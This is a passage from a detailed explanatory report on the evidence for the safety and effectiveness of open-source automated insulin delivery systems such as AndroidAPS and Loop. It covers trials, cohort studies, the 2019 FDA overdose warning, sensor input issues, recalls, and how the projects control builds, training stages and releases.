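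Lal and colleagues describe the other two trials. In Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a residential camp used a locked version of AAPS for three periods of three days each. They entered exact carbohydrate amounts in one period, gave only a rough description of each meal in another and gave no meal information in the third. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three periods, and there were no serious adverse events. However, the trial was too small and short to detect modest differences. In the other trial, 32 adults entered the same standard amount of carbohydrate for every meal instead of counting it. Their time in range was 79%, compared with 73% with conventional treatment without automated insulin.

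All of these trials used the OpenAPS algorithm, so they provide no direct evidence about Loop. The evidence also comes from a small, connected group of researchers. Martin de Bock, a paediatric diabetes specialist at the University of Otago, worked on both CREATE and CLOSE IT, and co-wrote the commentary on Nanayakkara's trial and the review by Lal and colleagues. Nanayakkara is an author of CLOSE IT. A replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence more than another trial by the same one, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and the glucose figures come from sensors rather than anyone's judgement.

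### Testing an algorithm and testing self-building

Home users build and set up AndroidAPS themselves, but CREATE participants did not build anything. The researchers gave each participant a phone with a "locked-down" version of AndroidAPS already installed, and a compatible pump that the researchers had chosen. This difference matters for a comparison with user-modified AI.

Participants also had a lot of help. For CREATE, ANZCTR lists at least six clinic visits and a private online forum where participants could help one another. Staff had a separate shared workspace where they could put questions to Lewis and Hamish Crocket, another investigator who knew the system well. In CLOSE IT, nobody could start on a pump until staff were satisfied with that person's training. Staff advised each participant on settings, checked everyone's glucose and insulin records weekly during the first 12 weeks,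 and were available 24 hours a day.

The trials also screened participants, while people who download the code face no such screening. CREATE excluded people who were pregnant, dependent on alcohol or drugs, or not fluent enough in English, and anyone else the investigators thought unsuitable.

These arrangements were sensible, and an ethics committee would probably have insisted on many of them. But they removed or reduced several of the risks of a home-built system. A participant couldn't install a badly altered fork. A clinician was likely to notice a basal schedule that was twice what it should be, which the software can't detect. When the pump batteries failed, the researchers arranged repairs for everyone, whereas a home user might not know that other people had the same fault.

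The trials provide good evidence that the OpenAPS algorithm, when installed correctly and used with reasonable settings, controls glucose much better than a pump and sensor without automation. They provide almost no evidence about how often people install it incorrectly or choose dangerous settings.

Self-building may be no more dangerous than the trials suggest. People who build their own system have chosen to do it and have usually spent a long time learning how it works, while most CREATE participants were new to automation, so experienced builders might do better than the participants did. De Bock told MDedge that the technical burden hadn't made people drop out, despite earlier worries that it would.

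Only data from people who set up their own systems can settle this. The Loop Observational Study followed such people. They had severe hypoglycaemia at a rate above the upper limit of 15 per 100 person-years from CREATE's first phase, but they used a different algorithm.

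## Cohorts, surveys and data shared by users

The main evidence about people who set up their own system is the Loop Observational Study. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 new Loop users in the United States for six months. The researchers gave no guidance on using Loop. Participants relied on instructions and advice from other users, and had no formal customer support if something broke.

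### Glucose control in the Loop study

The researchers advertised the study online and to people ordering a RileyLink, the radio device that connected an iPhone to the pump. Participants were aged 1 to 71 and joined between January and August 2019. Their phones sent glucose and insulin data to Tidepool. Participants also mailed finger-prick blood samples to a laboratory for an HbA1c test, which reflects average glucose over about the past three months. A common target for HbA1c is below 7%.

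| Measure | Before Loop | During six months on Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 67% | 73% |
| Time in range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 66% | 76% |
| HbA1c | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.40% | 0.36% |

Time in range rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 7.4), or just over an hour and a half a day. The gain appeared on the first day of Loop use and lasted all six months. Adults and children both benefited. As in CREATE, equipment caused many of the practical problems. Connection failures made up 27% of the issues people reported, and damaged or failed hardware another 10%.

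### Severe hypoglycaemia before and during the study

During the study, 35 participants had 51 confirmed episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years. That is higher than in trials of commercial systems, but the same group had reported a rate of 181 for the three months before they started, almost ten times as high. Lum and colleagues suggest that Loop substantially reduced the risk, but warn that they collected the two figures in different ways.

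| | Three months before Loop | Six months on Loop |
|---|---|---|
| How participants reported episodes | From memory, on joining | In answer to weekly texts or emails |
| Who decided what counted | The participant | Researchers, from a description |
| People with at least one episode | 97 of 545 (18%) | 35 of 558 (6%) |
| Episodes | 247 | 51 |
| Rate per 100 person-years | 181 | 18.7 |

Weekly prompts probably catch episodes that people would otherwise forget, which would make Loop look worse. The researchers' review would make Loop look better, because nobody applied it to the earlier episodes. The researchers confirmed an episode only if the description showed, for example, that the person had been too confused to treat themselves, had had a seizure or had passed out.

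A few people also account for most of the earlier figure. Twenty-nine participants, about 5%, each reported three or more episodes, and together they had 162 of the 247. Some may have been at very high risk, while others may have counted ordinary lows as severe. Counting people instead of episodes reduces this problem: 18% had a severe episode in the three months before Loop and 5% in the first three months on it. The fall is still large, but closer to fourfold than tenfold.

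The sensors recorded a much smaller change. Time below 54 mg/dL hardly changed, and the median number of sensor lows below that level fell from 0.8 to 0.7 a week. Severe episodes don't correspond exactly to sensor lows, but if they had fallen by 90%, the sensor data would probably show a larger drop. Loop probably made severe hypoglycaemia less common in this group, but by much less than tenfold.

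The rate was 27.3 per 100 person-years in the first three months, which implies a rate of roughly 10 in the next three. New users may still have been correcting their settings at first, or people may later have tired of answering the weekly question. Five of the 51 episodes involved a seizure or loss of consciousness, and the researchers attributed one of the milder episodes to Loop itself. No participant had confirmed ketoacidosis, though the researchers counted only cases that led to at least a night in hospital.

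### Surveys, donated data and the OPEN project

The patient-led OPEN project ran from 2019 to 2023 with European Union funding and more than 40 researchers. Its own summary, *Outcomes of Patient’s Evidence with Novel, Do-it-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Technology*, reports lower HbA1c and more time in range among users aged 2 to 77, whichever system they used. Users also scored highly on well-being and satisfaction with treatment. In interviews with 12 users about menstruation and menopause, many said they had noticed the effect on their insulin needs only after starting AID.

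In DIWHY, an online survey of 722 adults and 175 caregivers, average time in range rose from 63% to 80% and HbA1c fell from 7.1% to 6.2%, according to *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* (Morrison, Chong and colleagues, 2022). The gain in time in range is more than twice as large as in the Loop study, but respondents reported both the before and after figures themselves.

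Other users donated their device records to the OpenAPS Data Commons, and researchers analysed more than 53 years of sensor data from 80 of them. For 34 of the 80, the records also covered an earlier period when they used a sensor and pump without automation. Their time in range rose from 71% in that period to 80% with automation.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 62 publications up to the end of 2021, including 24 conference abstracts, and found no randomised trials. They saw "no great discrepancies" between self-reported and observed results. However, their own tables suggest a large discrepancy in time in range, especially if the donated OpenAPS records, which they class as self-reported, are grouped with the other sensor data. The comparison below leaves out a three-day study at a children's ski camp.

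| Source of the figures | Studies | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own reports | 4 | 58–64% | 80–81% | 16–23 points |
| Device records | 5 | 67–75% | 73–84% | 6–11 points |

The two groups of studies largely agree on how well people do with open-source AID but differ on how well they were doing before. The survey respondents may have started out worse, but they may also have remembered their old treatment as worse than it was.

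An earlier systematic review by Knoll and colleagues, several of whom worked on OPEN, covered 21 studies of commercial and open-source systems in everyday use. All seven open-source studies found lower HbA1c and more time in range, and the four that measured time below range found no increase, according to AJMC's *Commercially Developed, Open-Source AID Systems Deemed Safe and Effective* (2022). Knoll and colleagues concluded that both kinds of system were safe and effective.

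The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The two reviews cover many of the same studies, and keen users can answer several surveys and also donate their data. OPEN's researchers had to develop a way to find people who appeared in both of the datasets they used. Morrison and colleagues also found that none of the cohort studies adjusted for other possible causes of the improvement.

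### When a clinic installs the software

At BCDiabetes, a publicly funded clinic in Vancouver, engineers build Loop, iAPS and AAPS from the public code, and staff install and configure the app for each patient. Patients have three appointments to prepare and install the system, and can then have short daily check-ins for up to three weeks.

In *Open Source Artificial Pancreas Systems are safe and effective when supported in-clinic*, Samuel, Khan and colleagues describe the first 248 patients. Average time in range rose from 64% to about 80%. For the iPhone users, nine in ten of the group, the later figure covers only the week ending at a visit three weeks after installation. Staff were still helping many of them adjust their settings around then, so they may not have been able to sustain that result.

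Two patients had three episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in total, and nobody had ketoacidosis. Samuel and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.5 severe episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 1.4 among the clinic's other patients with type 1 diabetes. They counted all 248 people as users for the full two and a half years, although the clinic installed the systems gradually over that period. If it installed them at a steady pace, the true exposure was about half as long and the rate about 1 per 100 person-years, which is much closer to the other patients' rate.

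A 2025 conference poster by Alqahtani, Khan and colleagues, *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID*, extends the series to 1,442 patients and 1,840 person-years. Adults' time in range rose from 58% to 73% after one month and was 70% after a year. Children's rose from 52% to 63% after one month and was 62% after a year. There were four recorded cases of ketoacidosis, 14 patient-reported episodes of severe hypoglycaemia and no deaths.

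The clinic heard of 14 severe episodes, or about 0.8 per 100 person-years, and most of these patients used Loop. At the Loop study's rate, there would have been about 340. Staff support may explain some of the gap, since a clinician who configures the app can catch a dangerous setting. But a difference this large probably comes mainly from how each group counted episodes. The Loop researchers asked participants every week, whereas the clinic relied on patients to report episodes, and a person who recovers after a partner gives them juice may never mention it.

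### Longer follow-up and comparisons with commercial systems

The longest multi-centre follow-up comes from Britain. In *Long-term improvements in glycemia and user-reported outcomes*, Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues used records from 12 diabetes centres on 81 adults who had used open-source AID for an average of 1.7 years. HbA1c, which was measured in a laboratory and so did not depend on anyone's memory, fell from 7.3% to 6.5% in the 70 people with both measurements. Among the 60 people with complete records, six had a severe low in the year before starting and two had one during follow-up, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

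These before-and-after figures don't show whether open-source systems are better than commercial ones. Early comparisons favoured open source, but newer commercial systems have since caught up. In one early comparison, a 2021 study in Morrison's review, 30 open-source users averaged 78.5% of their time in range, compared with 68.2% for 38 people using Medtronic's 670G.

*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 young people in British Columbia using open-source AID with 55 using a commercial Tandem system. After 18 months, time in range was 62.1% with open source and 61.9% with Tandem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.7 to 6.1 points, so either system could be better by well over an hour a day. Only 30 of the open-source users and 33 of the Tandem users had sensor data at 18 months,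 and only 14 of the open-source users had an HbA1c result. One person in each group had a severe low, and nobody had ketoacidosis. Hejla and colleagues conclude that the open-source systems were non-inferior, although they set no non-inferiority margin in advance.

The open-source users in this study started at 61.4% and hardly improved. BCDiabetes had built and supported their systems too, yet its poster shows a gain of 10 points for children over the first year. The figures after a year are nearly the same in the two studies, at 62% and 63%, so the results differ almost entirely in the starting point. The two groups may overlap but aren't identical, which could explain the difference.

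Hejla and colleagues cite two other comparisons with similar results. One compared 26 young open-source users with 20 users of Medtronic's newer 780G. The other, a non-randomised study of adults in Montreal, was planned as a test of non-inferiority, according to ISRCTN's *Comparison between two types of novel insulin delivery systems among adults*. The evidence on commercial systems has the same gap, since no randomised trial had compared them directly with one another as of February 2026, according to Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*.

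### Who is missing from the data

People who build their own insulin systems are not typical of people with diabetes. In the Loop study, 86% of participants (or their parents, if the participants were children) had a university degree, and 70% of households earned at least $100,000 a year. Before starting, 58% had an HbA1c below 7%, compared with 21% of American adults with type 1 diabetes, according to Morrison and colleagues. BCDiabetes also selected for skill by turning away people who couldn't easily install the glucose sensor's software or didn't know their Apple ID.

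Users' skill and motivation probably make the systems look safer than they would be for an average patient, who might make more mistakes and take longer to notice them. OPEN surveyed people who were interested in open-source AID but hadn't started, and many doubted their own technical ability. If another person or an AI model built the system for them, they might start using it without the knowledge that earlier users had to acquire.

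People who start with good control tend to gain less because they have less room to improve. In *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life Among Loop Users*, a study of 24 people at one centre, median time in range was 58% before Loop and the median gain was 15 points. The same thing happens with commercial systems. An NHS pilot enrolled 570 adults whose HbA1c averaged 9.4%, and their time in range rose 27.7 points, from 34.2% to 61.9%, according to SPS's *Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes and Above-Target HbA1c*. Ranking systems by how much their users improved would therefore be a mistake.

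People who give up are harder to account for. Lum and colleagues enrolled 799 people and analysed 558. Most of the other 241 had supplied too little data or none. To be included in the analysis, a participant had to provide two weeks of sensor readings and evidence of having run Loop. Someone who never got the app working, or who had a frightening episode of low blood sugar in the first few days and went back to their old pump, could be missing from both the glucose and safety results. Another 77 people stopped sending Loop data later, and only 15 of them confirmed that they had quit.

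Excluding people with missing data affects the safety results more than the average glucose results. Even if everyone excluded had gained nothing, the average gain would still have been nearly 5 points, but a few serious events among them could change the rate of such events considerably. The later cohorts have the same weakness. Hejla and colleagues included only people who had used their system for at least six months, and the British results cover only those still using theirs at follow-up. Three people in the British audit had stopped, one of them because interference between apps had caused too much insulin delivery.

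The timing of the switch probably exaggerates the benefit. In DIWHY, 68% of adults said one reason they started was that they hadn't reached their goals with the treatment available to them. People often change treatment after a bad spell, and bad spells tend to end whatever they do. Severe lows may be more common than usual in the months before a switch, because having one is an obvious reason to look for something better. Without a control group of people who had equally bad months but didn't switch, nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

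### How far everyday data can go

Supporters of open-source AID reply that gains this large in ordinary use matter even without randomisation. Morrison and colleagues question whether a randomised trial suits a treatment that people choose, build and adjust for themselves. In its consensus statement, OPEN proposed that regulators consider data from everyday use when approving systems. Tidepool, which took part in the Loop study, planned to use the study's results to seek clearance for a commercial version of Loop.

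The argument is strong for glucose control. A gradual change in habits or the end of a bad spell would not normally raise time in range on the day someone switches to Loop. The "before" figure also averages 77 days, so one bad week would not have changed it much. The result is also consistent with the trials. Lum and colleagues note that automated systems typically add about 10 percentage points for people who start near 60%, as open-source AID did in CREATE, and less for people who start higher.

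The cohorts also fill some of the gaps in the trials. The Loop study covers an algorithm that those trials did not test and includes 67 children under 7, who were too young for CREATE. It also shows that hundreds of families got a system running without professional help and improved their glucose control, although it can't show how many tried and failed.

Everyday data are much weaker evidence about severe events. The rates of these events in the cohorts range from 0.8 to 18.7 per 100 person-years for largely the same software, and nobody knows how much of that range comes from differences in the patients, their support or how people counted the events. Finding out would require a comparison group and the same weekly questions for everyone.

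Deaths are easier to count, and BCDiabetes reported none. By the rule of three used for CREATE, no deaths in 1,840 person-years is consistent with a rate as high as about one death a year for every 600 users. A software fault that seriously harmed one user in 5,000 each year would have had less than a one-in-three chance of harming anyone in the clinic's series. A fault that rare is most likely to be discovered because someone reports it.

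## Reports of harm and software faults

On 17 May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed that someone using an unauthorised automated insulin system had received an overdose and needed medical attention. This is still the best-known case of serious harm from a home-built system. The FDA and the OpenAPS developers each published an account. Taken together, the accounts explain how the system's parts were connected but not which part failed.

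### The overdose made public in 2019

The person wore an FDA-authorised glucose sensor, which produces an electronic signal that software must convert into a glucose value. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), which restates the agency's notice, an unauthorised device received the signal and converted it with an algorithm the FDA had never evaluated. The device repeatedly sent values that were too high to an automated dosing system, also unauthorised, which gave too much insulin in response.

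The OpenAPS developers named some of the parts. Mulero (2019) quotes their statement in *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* and notes that the FDA declined to comment on specific products.

| | FDA | OpenAPS developers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A patient, country not given | One patient outside the United States |
| Sensor | An authorised sensor | Abbott's FreeStyle Libre |
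| Device that converted the signal | An unauthorised device | A MiaoMiao reader |
| Dosing system | An unauthorised automated system | An unspecified home-built loop with an unspecified version of the OpenAPS algorithm |
| Cause | Unclear | No further information, despite asking |

The accounts are consistent but differ in emphasis. The developers stressed that this was a single patient. The FDA used the case to warn about patients combining parts that nobody had tested together and about companies illegally selling unauthorised glucose monitors. It described the monitoring system in this case as illegally marketed, so at least one suspect part was a commercial product rather than volunteers' code. The Los Angeles Times headline, *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning*, doesn't make that distinction. "Unauthorised" here means unauthorised in the United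 States, so the monitoring system may have been legal where the patient lived.

The FDA could not tell whether the converted values were wrong or a bug had made the dosing software misinterpret the signal it received. If the reader was at fault, anyone using one with an automated system was at risk and could protect themselves by changing it. If the dosing software was at fault, other people might have been using software with the same bug, and the developers needed to know the version to look for it, but nobody had told them.

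Neither account gives the person's true glucose, the amount of insulin delivered, or the settings in use, so it is impossible to tell whether the safety caps worked as designed or whether the user had raised them.

The caps could have worked as designed and still allowed an overdose. In the earlier worked example, a single false reading of 220 mg/dL led to at most one extra unit. If the false reading repeats, the program adds insulin until it reaches the user's limit of 2 units on board, enough to lower true glucose from 120 to about 40 mg/dL. As that insulin acts, it stops counting as "on board", so the program adds more. Because the cap limits only the insulin that has not yet acted, a false reading that lasts all night can lead to a total dose above 2 units.

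OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS said in a joint statement on Twitter that the patient had recovered, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. They also told users, "We want you to report adverse events on DIY systems". JDRF, a type 1 diabetes charity, also encouraged people to report them. But without knowing the software version or settings involved, the projects couldn't tell users what to stop using or change.

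### Other harms with a known cause

Few other cases are explained even this well. The clearest are the app interference in the British audit, the one episode of severe low blood sugar that researchers attributed to Loop, and the battery faults in CREATE, which are the best documented because a trial team was monitoring participants.

Researchers often didn't count the events that would reveal a dangerous fault. Of the 62 publications that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, nine reported how often users had hypoglycaemia or how long they spent below range, and only two reported the frequency of severe hypoglycaemia. One trial in the review recorded no severe hypoglycaemia and no ketoacidosis in 12 AndroidAPS users over 12 weeks. The trial covered less than three person-years of use, so by the rule of three it can't exclude a rate of one severe event per person per year.

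Time below range fell in most of the studies in the review, but not in two studies of AndroidAPS in children. In one, school-age children went from spending 2.6% of their time slightly below range to 3.8% over six months. In the other, 22 children spent 5% of their time low over three nights, compared with 3% on a pump and sensor without automation. Neither result shows that the software was at fault. Three nights is very short, and the children may have been more active than usual. Still, the average improvement in adults doesn't guarantee that every group has fewer lows.

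Users' own impressions vary too widely to make up for the missing data. In one survey, 17.9% of users said they had fewer episodes of low blood sugar since starting to use the systems, and in another, 74% did.

### A loop fed with readings every minute

Changing the input can alter the dose even when the algorithm stays the same. The OpenAPS developers wrote oref0, and later oref1, when sensors typically reported every five minutes. Some newer sensors can report a value every minute, and third-party apps can pass those values to AndroidAPS.

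In February 2025 the diabetes-technology blog Diabettech published *CGM*, which describes a test of two copies of AndroidAPS running side by side with settings meant to be identical. One received readings from a Dexcom sensor every five minutes and controlled the blogger's own pump. The other received readings from a Libre sensor every minute and controlled a second pump, which was not connected to anyone and discharged its insulin. The settings allowed both to give a supermicrobolus, the small automatic bolus introduced with oref1, as often as every three minutes.

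Over the first week, the system on one-minute readings delivered an average of 63.8 units of insulin a day, about 41% more than the other system's 45.2. The share it gave as boluses, which the program can't take back, was about twice as large.

The most likely mechanism is that more frequent readings give AndroidAPS more chances to deliver a microbolus. It limits the size of each microbolus, but each new reading can trigger another. Readings every five minutes allow at most 12 an hour, while readings every minute, with a minimum of three minutes between microboluses, allow 20. More frequent readings also expose the system to more sensor noise, so it has more chances to dose on a false rise. Maximum insulin on board still applies, but a user who chose that limit with five-minute readings in mind may have set it high enough to allow many extra microboluses.

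The test can't show that a person on one-minute readings would really receive 41% more insulin, for several reasons:

- When the author temporarily reduced the insulin settings on the connected system by 15%, the change did not carry over to the other one. If that difference had lasted all week and doses had scaled with it, it would explain about 8 of the 18.6 extra units.
- The connected system smoothed its readings and the other did not. They also used different makes of sensor.
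- Insulin from the second pump never reached the author's body. Its program would have expected that insulin to lower glucose, seen a smaller fall than it forecast, and possibly added more.

The author acknowledged the difference in settings and the disconnected pump. A reader commented that a test on one person could not settle the matter. That is a fair criticism of the 41% figure, but such a test is enough to show that the change of input should have a proper trial before people use it while they sleep.

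One-minute readings also drained the phone's battery, a problem that was easier to see. AndroidAPS had to recalculate five times as often and store more data, so the battery lasted well under a day, and the automation stops when the phone dies.

Diabettech also found that some of the one-minute values may not be valid. Abbott's app often shows the data as unavailable at those points, but an open-source tool may accept the value and use it to dose insulin. A user who bypasses the manufacturer's app to get more data may therefore also bypass a filter that the manufacturer considered necessary. Nobody knows whether something like this happened in the 2019 overdose, but in both cases the software between the sensor and the algorithm determined what data the algorithm received.

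One remedy is to leave five minutes between microboluses, which the author concluded was short enough because the program can still adjust the basal rate in between. One of the smoothing options in AAPS makes the system act only every five minutes, even if readings arrive every minute. Diabettech's *A close up view of Libre CGM data via Diabox…* recommended smoothing because it makes accidental overdelivery much less likely, and noted that most commercial systems also smooth their data. But smoothing can delay the response when glucose really is falling, and responding sooner to such falls was one of the reasons for wanting faster readings.

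Diabettech was still covering the subject in October 2026, when it ran an article on an oref-based loop fed with minute-by-minute data. The title included the phrase "a predictable outcome". Users learned about the problem from a blog and from discussions in user groups, which don't reach someone who set up the same combination two years ago and stopped reading.

### Recalls of approved devices

Approved devices have some of the same faults. On 5 September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that could give falsely high readings, the same kind of error that led to the 2019 overdose. ACP's *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024) reports two injuries and a risk of severe hypoglycaemia. Users could check online whether their sensor's serial number was covered by the recall.

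Dexcom recalled receivers, the handheld units that display sensor readings, because the speaker that sounds alarms could stop working without warning. NTD's *FDA Assigns Blood Sugar Tracker Its Highest Recall Alert* reports that the FDA put the recall in Class 1, the category for faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

Phones create a similar risk for approved and home-built systems. In a February alert, the FDA (2025) described reports of people who did not receive or hear smartphone warnings from their diabetes devices. It told patients to check their alert settings regularly, especially after changing phones or updating the software. An ordinary phone update could also silence a home-built system's alarms.

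In June 2019, about six weeks after the overdose warning, Medtronic recalled certain MiniMed pumps because an attacker might be able to exploit their wireless link to other devices. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm, according to AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019). The security weakness behind the recall was much the same openness that had made the first home-built systems possible.

A more serious allegation about an approved sensor appeared in December 2025. In *Seven diabetes patients die due to undisclosed bug in Abbott's glucose monitors*, pabs3 (2025) shared a post on a discussion board from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that promotes open-source software. A person with type 1 diabetes who had worked on OpenAPS replied that the story did "not make very much sense". The commenter argued that no sensor has ever been that reliable and that patients learn to check readings with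 a finger-prick. This argument shows how hard it is to assign a cause when a device gives a wrong number and a person or program acts on it, but it doesn't rule out that the sensors were at fault.

### Why the two records don't give comparable rates

Comparing one publicised overdose with a list of recalls doesn't show whether home-built systems are more or less safe than commercial ones.

Manufacturers must report serious harm they learn about, and regulators can make them investigate. Volunteers who publish free code have no such duty. The FDA encourages patients and clinicians to report problems with unauthorised devices, but reporting is voluntary. Users may also stay silent because they are embarrassed about a wrong setting or fear that a doctor will disapprove. Reports about approved devices are also incomplete, because a manufacturer can't report an injury it never hears about.

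The number of open-source users is just as uncertain. At the time of the overdose, Diabetes Voice (2019) reported only that "thousands" of people used these systems. Later figures range from the 3,262 people who had registered with OpenAPS to estimates in the tens of thousands.

These two uncertainties multiply. The table shows the true rate per 100 person-years under different assumptions, for a hypothetical year in which five serious harms among open-source users became public.

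| Number of users | If people reported every harm | If people reported one harm in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,262 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.017 | 0.33 |

The highest figure is more than 180 times the lowest, though both are based on the same five reports. A reporting rate of one in 20 is not an extreme assumption, since the BCDiabetes clinic heard of about one severe low for every 24 expected from the Loop study's rate.

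The two records also count different things. A recall describes a defect, which may have injured many people or nobody, and one notice can cover very many devices. Open-source developers usually fix a defect by releasing a new version, so a fault that would have led to a recall in a commercial product may appear only as a line in the changelog. Many harms could also belong in either record. If an AndroidAPS user has severe low blood sugar because an approved sensor reads too high, the sensor's manufacturer may count it, the AndroidAPS developers may hear about it, or nobody may report it.

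The manufacturer of a faulty sensor can use serial numbers to tell users whether theirs is affected. The open-source projects have no register of who is running which version, so developers who find a dangerous bug can publish a fix and a warning but can't check that everyone at risk has seen them.

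## How the community controls who runs what

The developers of open-source insulin systems can decide how people get the software, how quickly it takes control of the pump and which changes go into the official version. They can't recall a bad version or stop people from using a good version badly. The volunteers who help new users decide what help to refuse.

Many of the community's rules depend on trust. AndroidAPS considers it essential for every user to build the app, work through its training stages, back up their settings, install new versions and monitor the system. It also tells people to use only approved, unmodified pumps and sensors. It warns people not to use the app if they take SGLT-2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that make ketoacidosis more likely when insulin is reduced, but the app can't tell what drugs someone takes. OpenAPS says that anyone who uses its tools agrees to take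 full responsibility and release the contributors from liability.

### Building the app yourself

AAPS and Loop are not in the app stores. Each user has to compile the app, turning the public code into a program that runs on their phone. Both projects give a legal reason. According to AAPS's *FAQ for loopers*, European rules forbid people from distributing an unapproved medical device, even for free, but let them build one for themselves. The Loop developers take the same position in LoopDocs' *Loop FAQs*, writing, "we are not distributors".

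Building also takes effort, which probably puts off people who aren't committed. Tech4Humanity Lab counted seven steps to set up Loop, including registering as an Apple developer and buying a separate radio device. The cost was $300 to start and $100 a year after that, on top of an iPhone. Experienced users run build workshops, but they only advise while the new user does the work, according to a University of Birmingham blog post on whether these helpers could be liable for harm.

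It is less clear how much people learn from building the app. Compiling it shows them how to install a fix later, and may make them realise that nobody else is responsible for the result. It doesn't teach them how much insulin they need. They have to learn that from the documentation, which the Loop developers complain that new users often skip because they are so excited to start.

Building has also become much easier. According to AAPS, its users once needed Android Studio, a programming tool that mostly developers use now. AAPS's *Browser build* recommends a method that lets Android users build the app on their phone without installing any other software. According to LoopDocs, a Loop user's copy of the code updates within a week of each release and builds the new version automatically. Users get fixes sooner this way, but they can also receive new dosing software without having read anything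 about it. The legal rule is still that users must not give a copy to anyone else.

Self-builders also depend on large technology companies. In August 2025, Loop and Learn (2025) reported that some automatic builds were failing because of a resource problem at GitHub, the site that hosts the code and builds the apps. The developers changed the timing of the builds and asked users to check when their current build would expire. Google set a September 2026 deadline for Android developers to verify their identity. In the countries covered, people can't newly install apps from unverified developers in the usual way, although Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* describes a route for people who build apps for their own devices.

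### AndroidAPS's training stages

AAPS prepares its users through ten "objectives" as well as through building the app. A new installation has most of its functions locked, and the user unlocks them by completing the objectives in order. AAPS's *Completing the Objectives* estimates about six weeks for the first eight, then up to three months or longer for the other two.

| Objective | What the user must do | Compulsory wait | What the program can do |
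|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect a sensor, a pump and a reporting service | None | Show data |
| 2 | Practise basic controls, such as disconnecting the pump for a shower | None | Show data |
| 3 | Pass a multiple-choice exam | None | Show data |
| 4 | Carry out at least 20 of the program's suggestions by hand | 7 days | Suggest basal changes |
| 5 | Study how it reaches its suggestions and set a maximum basal rate | None, but about 7 days | Suggest basal changes |
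| 6 | Let it respond to low glucose | 5 days | Reduce or stop basal insulin |
| 7 | Close the loop and gradually raise the limit on insulin on board | 1 day | Also add basal insulin |
| 8 | Review the settings | 7 days | Also adjust for changes in insulin sensitivity |
| 9 | Read about supermicroboluses and start using them | 28 days | Also give small automatic boluses |
| 10 | Write a simple automatic rule | 28 days | Also follow the user's own rules |

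The compulsory waits add up to 76 days. At least 12 of those days pass before the program can add insulin to treat high glucose, and at least 20 before it can give microboluses. Users can go through the early stages with a virtual pump, which delivers no insulin, but they need a real one to go beyond objective 5.

The exam is hard to pass by guessing. A question may have several correct answers. A wrong choice locks the question for an hour, after which the answers may appear in a different order. If an update adds a question, existing users have to answer it, but they keep the functions they have already unlocked.

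Objective 6 is probably the most useful for safety. AAPS sets maximum insulin on board to zero, as OpenAPS does by default, so the program can only cut basal insulin or make up for an earlier cut. Suppose a user has entered a basal rate of 2 units an hour but needs only 1, a mistake the dose caps can't catch. The program would keep stopping the insulin, and the documentation tells users to check during these five days that this isn't happening too often. This gives the user a chance to find the mistake before the program can add to it.

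However, none of the objectives sets a standard for glucose control. The waiting periods give people time to find a wrong setting but don't require them to look for one, so someone could see the pump stopping every night, ignore it and move on after five days.

The developers have also changed the stages over time. According to AAPS's *Release notes*, version 3.2, released in October 2023, required users to reach an eleventh objective before they could use DynamicISF, which adjusts the insulin sensitivity factor automatically. The current list ends at ten and has no separate stage for that feature. Loop users have had more freedom from the start. They could choose to close the loop as soon as they finished setup, according to Tech4Humanity Lab.

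### How a code change reaches users

Anyone can propose a change to AAPS by editing a copy of the code and opening a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the change. Testers can build and try the changed app before the maintainers accept it, according to AAPS's *Development branch*. Accepted changes go into a development version, run by experienced users who understand that they may need to install bug fixes at short notice. That version starts with automatic dosing turned off. If the changes work well, the developers release them in the "master" version that most people use.

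The AAPS introduction calls the master version "fully tested", but this refers to testing by developers and volunteer users, not a clinical trial. The introduction also gives no fixed standard that a change must meet before release. A small group of testers would probably notice a crash or a lost connection within days but could easily miss a rare dosing error.

Some releases are also too big for volunteers to check closely. Version 3.2 added more than 110,000 lines of code and changed 6,884 files. The project has since added many automated tests, though tests of individual functions can't catch every problem.

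Much of the work falls on a few people. In the release notes for AndroidAPS 3.4.2.3, six of the nine changes are credited to Kozak, who started the project. Racklyeft, who wrote Loop, eventually handed it to other developers because maintaining it had become overwhelming. Anyone is allowed to review a change, but if too few people understand the code, there may be nobody who can review it properly.

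Users can't always tell from the release notes how serious a fault was. A 2026 update corrected the calculation of "carbs on board", the app's estimate of the carbohydrate a user has eaten but not yet absorbed. The only other detail in the entry is that the fix "covers dangerous edge case". Users who can read code could look up the change, but most people would not know whether they had been at risk.

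Releases can also remove restrictions. The December 2024 version let people with FreeStyle Libre 2 and 3 sensors use always-on microboluses if they had the latest version of a compatible sensor app. The maintainers made that decision for thousands of people, many of whom would be asleep when the system delivered the extra boluses.

### How warnings spread

AAPS has no register of users, but the app reminds them to update. The reminders come once a week at first, then every three days when the current version has less than four weeks left, and daily in the last two weeks. They appear after noon so that they don't disturb anyone at night.

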